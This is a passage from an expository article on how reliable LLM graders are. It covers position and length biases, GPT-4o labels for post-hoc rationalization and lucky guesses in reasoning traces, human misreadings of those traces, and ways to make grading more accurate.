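Some evaluation programs compare the probabilities of the possible verdicts at the grader's first token and take the most likely one, instead of letting the grader write a reply. Constrained decoding does much the same if the schema puts the verdict first. This takes little compute and never produces a parsing error, but it forces a verdict even when the grader would have started by reasoning.

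Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied how this affects position bias, a grader's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. They showed graders two responses, asked which was better, then swapped the order and asked again. A grader that picks the same position both times has chosen a different response each time.

The graders had up to 8 billion parameters and thinking turned off. The prompt required a one-character answer, but they often started to reason instead. On a set of technical questions, Qwen3-8B would have started its answer with a verdict in both presentation orders for only about half of the pairs.

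This didn't happen for 924 pairs across the Qwen3 graders. Swapping the responses in these pairs changed the forced first-token verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the graders could write before deciding. In 827 of the 829 changes under the forced method, the grader had picked whichever response came first. A forced verdict from a grader that hasn't yet reached a decision therefore mostly reflects the order of the responses.

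Accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of the ten test conditions, because the graders were close to guessing on these pairs under either method. Forcing a verdict therefore does little harm to judgments of which response won, but it badly distorts measurements of the grader's position bias.

Graders also sometimes opened with one verdict and then reasoned to the other, as in the car wash reply that began "Short answer: Walk". Villuri and colleagues checked 300 pairs per grader on which the model opened with a verdict. The final verdict differed from the opening one in 5.5% of the readable replies from Qwen3-4B, 2.8% from Qwen3-8B and none from Llama 3.1 8B.

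### Preferences for longer replies

Grader models differ in their length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared responses with versions that had extra text added. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama preferred the longer versions, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04).

When the shorter version was incomplete, all the graders usually chose the longer one, with accuracies of 88 to 100%. A truncated trace would probably lose with any of these graders. Padding a template-filled trace might raise its score with Gemini or Llama but lower it with Claude.

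Newer graders don't seem to be less biased overall than GPT-4o. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests for different biases and counted how many verdicts changed beyond what chance would explain. The average was 14.0 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o, and 9.7 for the median of five graders from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. An average over twelve tests can hide improvements in some of them.

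### Labels for post-hoc reasoning and lucky guesses

Graders can also label what happens in a trace. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o do this for 15,282 traces from 15 models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. It saw the question, the correct answer and the model's full output, and gave a yes or no for each label. Two of the labels concern reasoning that didn't produce the answer:

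- **Post-hoc rationalization:** the model appears to give the answer first and then make up reasoning. The label applies if the reasoning "seems reverse-engineered and does not support the conclusion".
- **Lucky guess:** the answer is correct, but the reasoning is wrong or irrelevant.

To find out which labels predicted correct answers, the researchers calculated what they call lift:

lift = P(correct | label present) − P(correct | label absent)

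The table gives the results in percent for the 8,282 traces from text-only models. Lucky guesses are missing because they are correct by definition.

| Behaviour labelled in the trace | Accuracy when present | Accuracy when absent | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right subject knowledge | 90.8 | 10.5 | +80.3 |
| Confidence fits the strength of the reasoning | 99.6 | 20.0 | +79.6 |
| Recognizes missing information | 95.2 | 42.5 | +52.7 |
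| Corrects itself | 71.3 | 58.9 | +12.4 |
| Tests several possibilities | 62.7 | 61.7 | +1.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 51.4 | 65.3 | −13.9 |
| Post-hoc rationalization | 24.8 | 76.3 | −51.5 |

Self-correction, testing possibilities and expressing uncertainty were weak or negative signs of a correct answer, even though they make a trace look careful. Reasoning models showed these behaviours far more often than other models did. On MATH-500, for example, reasoning models corrected themselves in 54.6% of traces, compared with 12.5% for the other models.

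Some of these behaviours may look unhelpful only because models show them more on hard questions. Nyandwi and colleagues therefore compared eight traces from the same model on the same question. For the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, traces with self-correction were 27 points more accurate than those without, while expressing uncertainty made almost no difference. Well-matched confidence was still strongly linked to accuracy, with a difference of 31 points.

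The researchers also tried prompting the model for these behaviours. When they prompted Qwen3-4B to match its confidence to its reasoning, use the right subject knowledge and look for missing information, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.8% to 90.6%. When they prompted it to express doubt at every step, accuracy fell to 80.2%. They call this test preliminary because each prompt changed several things at once.

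### How reliable the labels were

Three other models labelled 600 of the traces and agreed with GPT-4o on 83.7 to 88.8% of the labels. Some of this agreement is expected by chance because some labels nearly always have the same value, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.46 to 0.56. The researchers also checked 120 traces and agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of decisions about six behaviours. Neither agreement rate is specific to post-hoc rationalization, and graders did poorly on PatternEval's similar label, performative reasoning.

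A larger problem is that GPT-4o had the correct answer, so it could label the same confident tone as justified when a trace's answer was right and overconfident when it was wrong. It labeled confidence as fitting the reasoning in 84.7% of correct traces but only 0.6% of incorrect ones. The label may therefore partly reflect whether the answer was right, which would inflate its lift.

Nyandwi and colleagues argue that the confidence label reflects more than correctness, because GPT-4o gave it to only 3.4% of lucky guesses, all of which have correct answers. But GPT-4o also decided which traces were lucky guesses, and after labelling the reasoning bad, it would naturally label the confidence unjustified too. Relabelling some traces without the correct answer would show how much this affected the results.

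### Whether wording can show which came first

The definition of post-hoc rationalization covers both whether the answer came first and whether the reasoning supports it, which are separate questions. On a set of visual puzzles, reasoning models got only 36.5% of answers right, and GPT-4o labeled 79.1% of their traces as post-hoc rationalization. The models may well have guessed often, but a genuine attempt that went wrong could also get the label if its steps didn't support its conclusion.

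The label would miss post-hoc reasoning that is sound. A model can write "60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs, and 5 × 3 = 15" whether it had the answer before writing these steps or reached it through them, so no grader or person could tell which from the wording.

Human readers and grader models can still agree about the wording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), annotators read the first third of a model's analysis of a moral question and decided whether it already leaned towards a verdict. On 99 traces, they agreed with a grader model's labels 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. This agreement makes the labels usable as descriptions of the text, but it doesn't show when the model that wrote the analysis settled on its verdict, which could have been before the first word or after the part the annotators read.

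Cox and colleagues had to probe the models' activations to look for evidence of that. Traces with a known history would be a good test for graders. A researcher could mix ordinary traces with ones written from a given answer, like those Peng and colleagues studied, and see whether a grader can tell them apart.

### What readers get wrong about a trace

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of a trace influenced later parts. They used traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 GSM8K problems. For a chosen sentence in a trace, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the chosen sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

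The researchers turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Participants saw a trace up to the chosen sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and had to pick the one whose removal would change the chosen sentence. They also saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion. The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and could earn a bonus for a good score.

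Participants were right 29% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. A background in science or experience with AI made no significant difference, and neither did spending longer on a question. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right about 40% of the time.

Participants also scored higher on DeepSeek R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%). The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that people often misjudged which sentences in those traces were important.

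One question shows why the task is so hard. A runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the chosen sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model started its next sentence differently. A more natural choice is the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres, but deleting it changes little because the model can still read that number in the problem.

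In this example, the deletion changed what the model wrote next but may not have changed its method or its answer. Levy and colleagues conclude that readers misunderstand how the models use their reasoning. The results support this conclusion for the influence of single sentences, but they don't show that people would do as badly at judging whether the calculation is right or whether the answer depends on it. The problems were also easy enough for both models to solve every time, so probably few individual sentences were essential.

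Length can mislead human readers as well as grader models. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers without making the users more accurate.

### Showing the answer first

Putting the answer at the top saves readers time. Reasoning can run to hundreds of words even for a simple question, and someone who only needs the price of 60 pens shouldn't have to read it all. An answer at the top also gives readers a claim to check. If they know the answer given is 15 dollars, they can look for the step that produces it, and will notice if the reasoning reaches a different answer.

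The danger is that readers will act on a wrong first line, as they might with the car wash reply.

Developers can avoid this by displaying the output in a different order from the one in which the model writes it. If a JSON schema puts the reasoning first, the program can still show the answer at the top. The user has to wait for the reasoning to finish, which could be a problem for a live product like InterviewMate. A thinking section has the same advantage and causes the same delay.

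Seeing the answer first could also make people less critical of the reasoning that follows. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same replies, some containing errors, with the answer first for one group and last for the other, and counting the errors each group finds. It should also record how long people take, since saving time is the main reason to put the answer first.

### How the errors of graders and people compare

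Grader models make some errors that people rarely make, such as accepting a blank response because the reference answer is correct. They share other weaknesses with people, such as a preference for long replies.

People can still be better than models at finding errors that require expertise to spot. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected long solutions in medicine, maths, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and had experts verify them or mark specific errors. On some tasks, experts did better than the best models of the time. But experts are slow, and few projects could pay them to read 15,282 traces.

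### Remedies

A reference answer helps a grader judge the final answer but doesn't prevent every error, since the graders that accepted empty replies all had one. It can even make a grader worse at judging the reasoning, because the grader may judge the steps less strictly when the final answer matches the reference.

Graders' ratings can be much more useful when the question is more specific. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, three graders gave 84 to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether the reasons were true. Those ratings were little better than chance at identifying explanations that would help someone get a request approved, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.62. A true reason may not be the only one, so fixing the problem it names may not be enough. When the question was whether changing the named facts would get the request approved, Luna's ratings had an AUC of 0.96.

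Checking each step makes it harder to miss bad reasoning behind a right answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that most research on helping people oversee models records only whether a judge correctly accepts or rejects a solution. By that measure, a judge who rejects a flawed solution for the wrong reason still gets credit. If the errors are marked in advance, researchers can check whether the judge identified them correctly. Recchia and colleagues also cite a study in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read model-written critiques.

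Graders can also work in a fixed order. In one procedure from *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), the grader must quote evidence, then score the candidates, then rank them. This prevents it from writing reasons to fit a ranking it has already written, though it could still pick quotations to fit a ranking it has reached but not yet written.

Hiding the final answer should keep it from influencing a judgement of the reasoning. The annotators in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* came close to this, since they labelled early commitment without seeing the last two-thirds of the analysis. But they did see any summary at the start of the reply, so they would have seen a verdict placed there. A program that hides answers would have to remove them everywhere, including from the last step of the working. In the well-formed pens trace, it would have to delete the 15 from both "5 × 3 = 15" and the answer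 line, and the reader could still calculate it.
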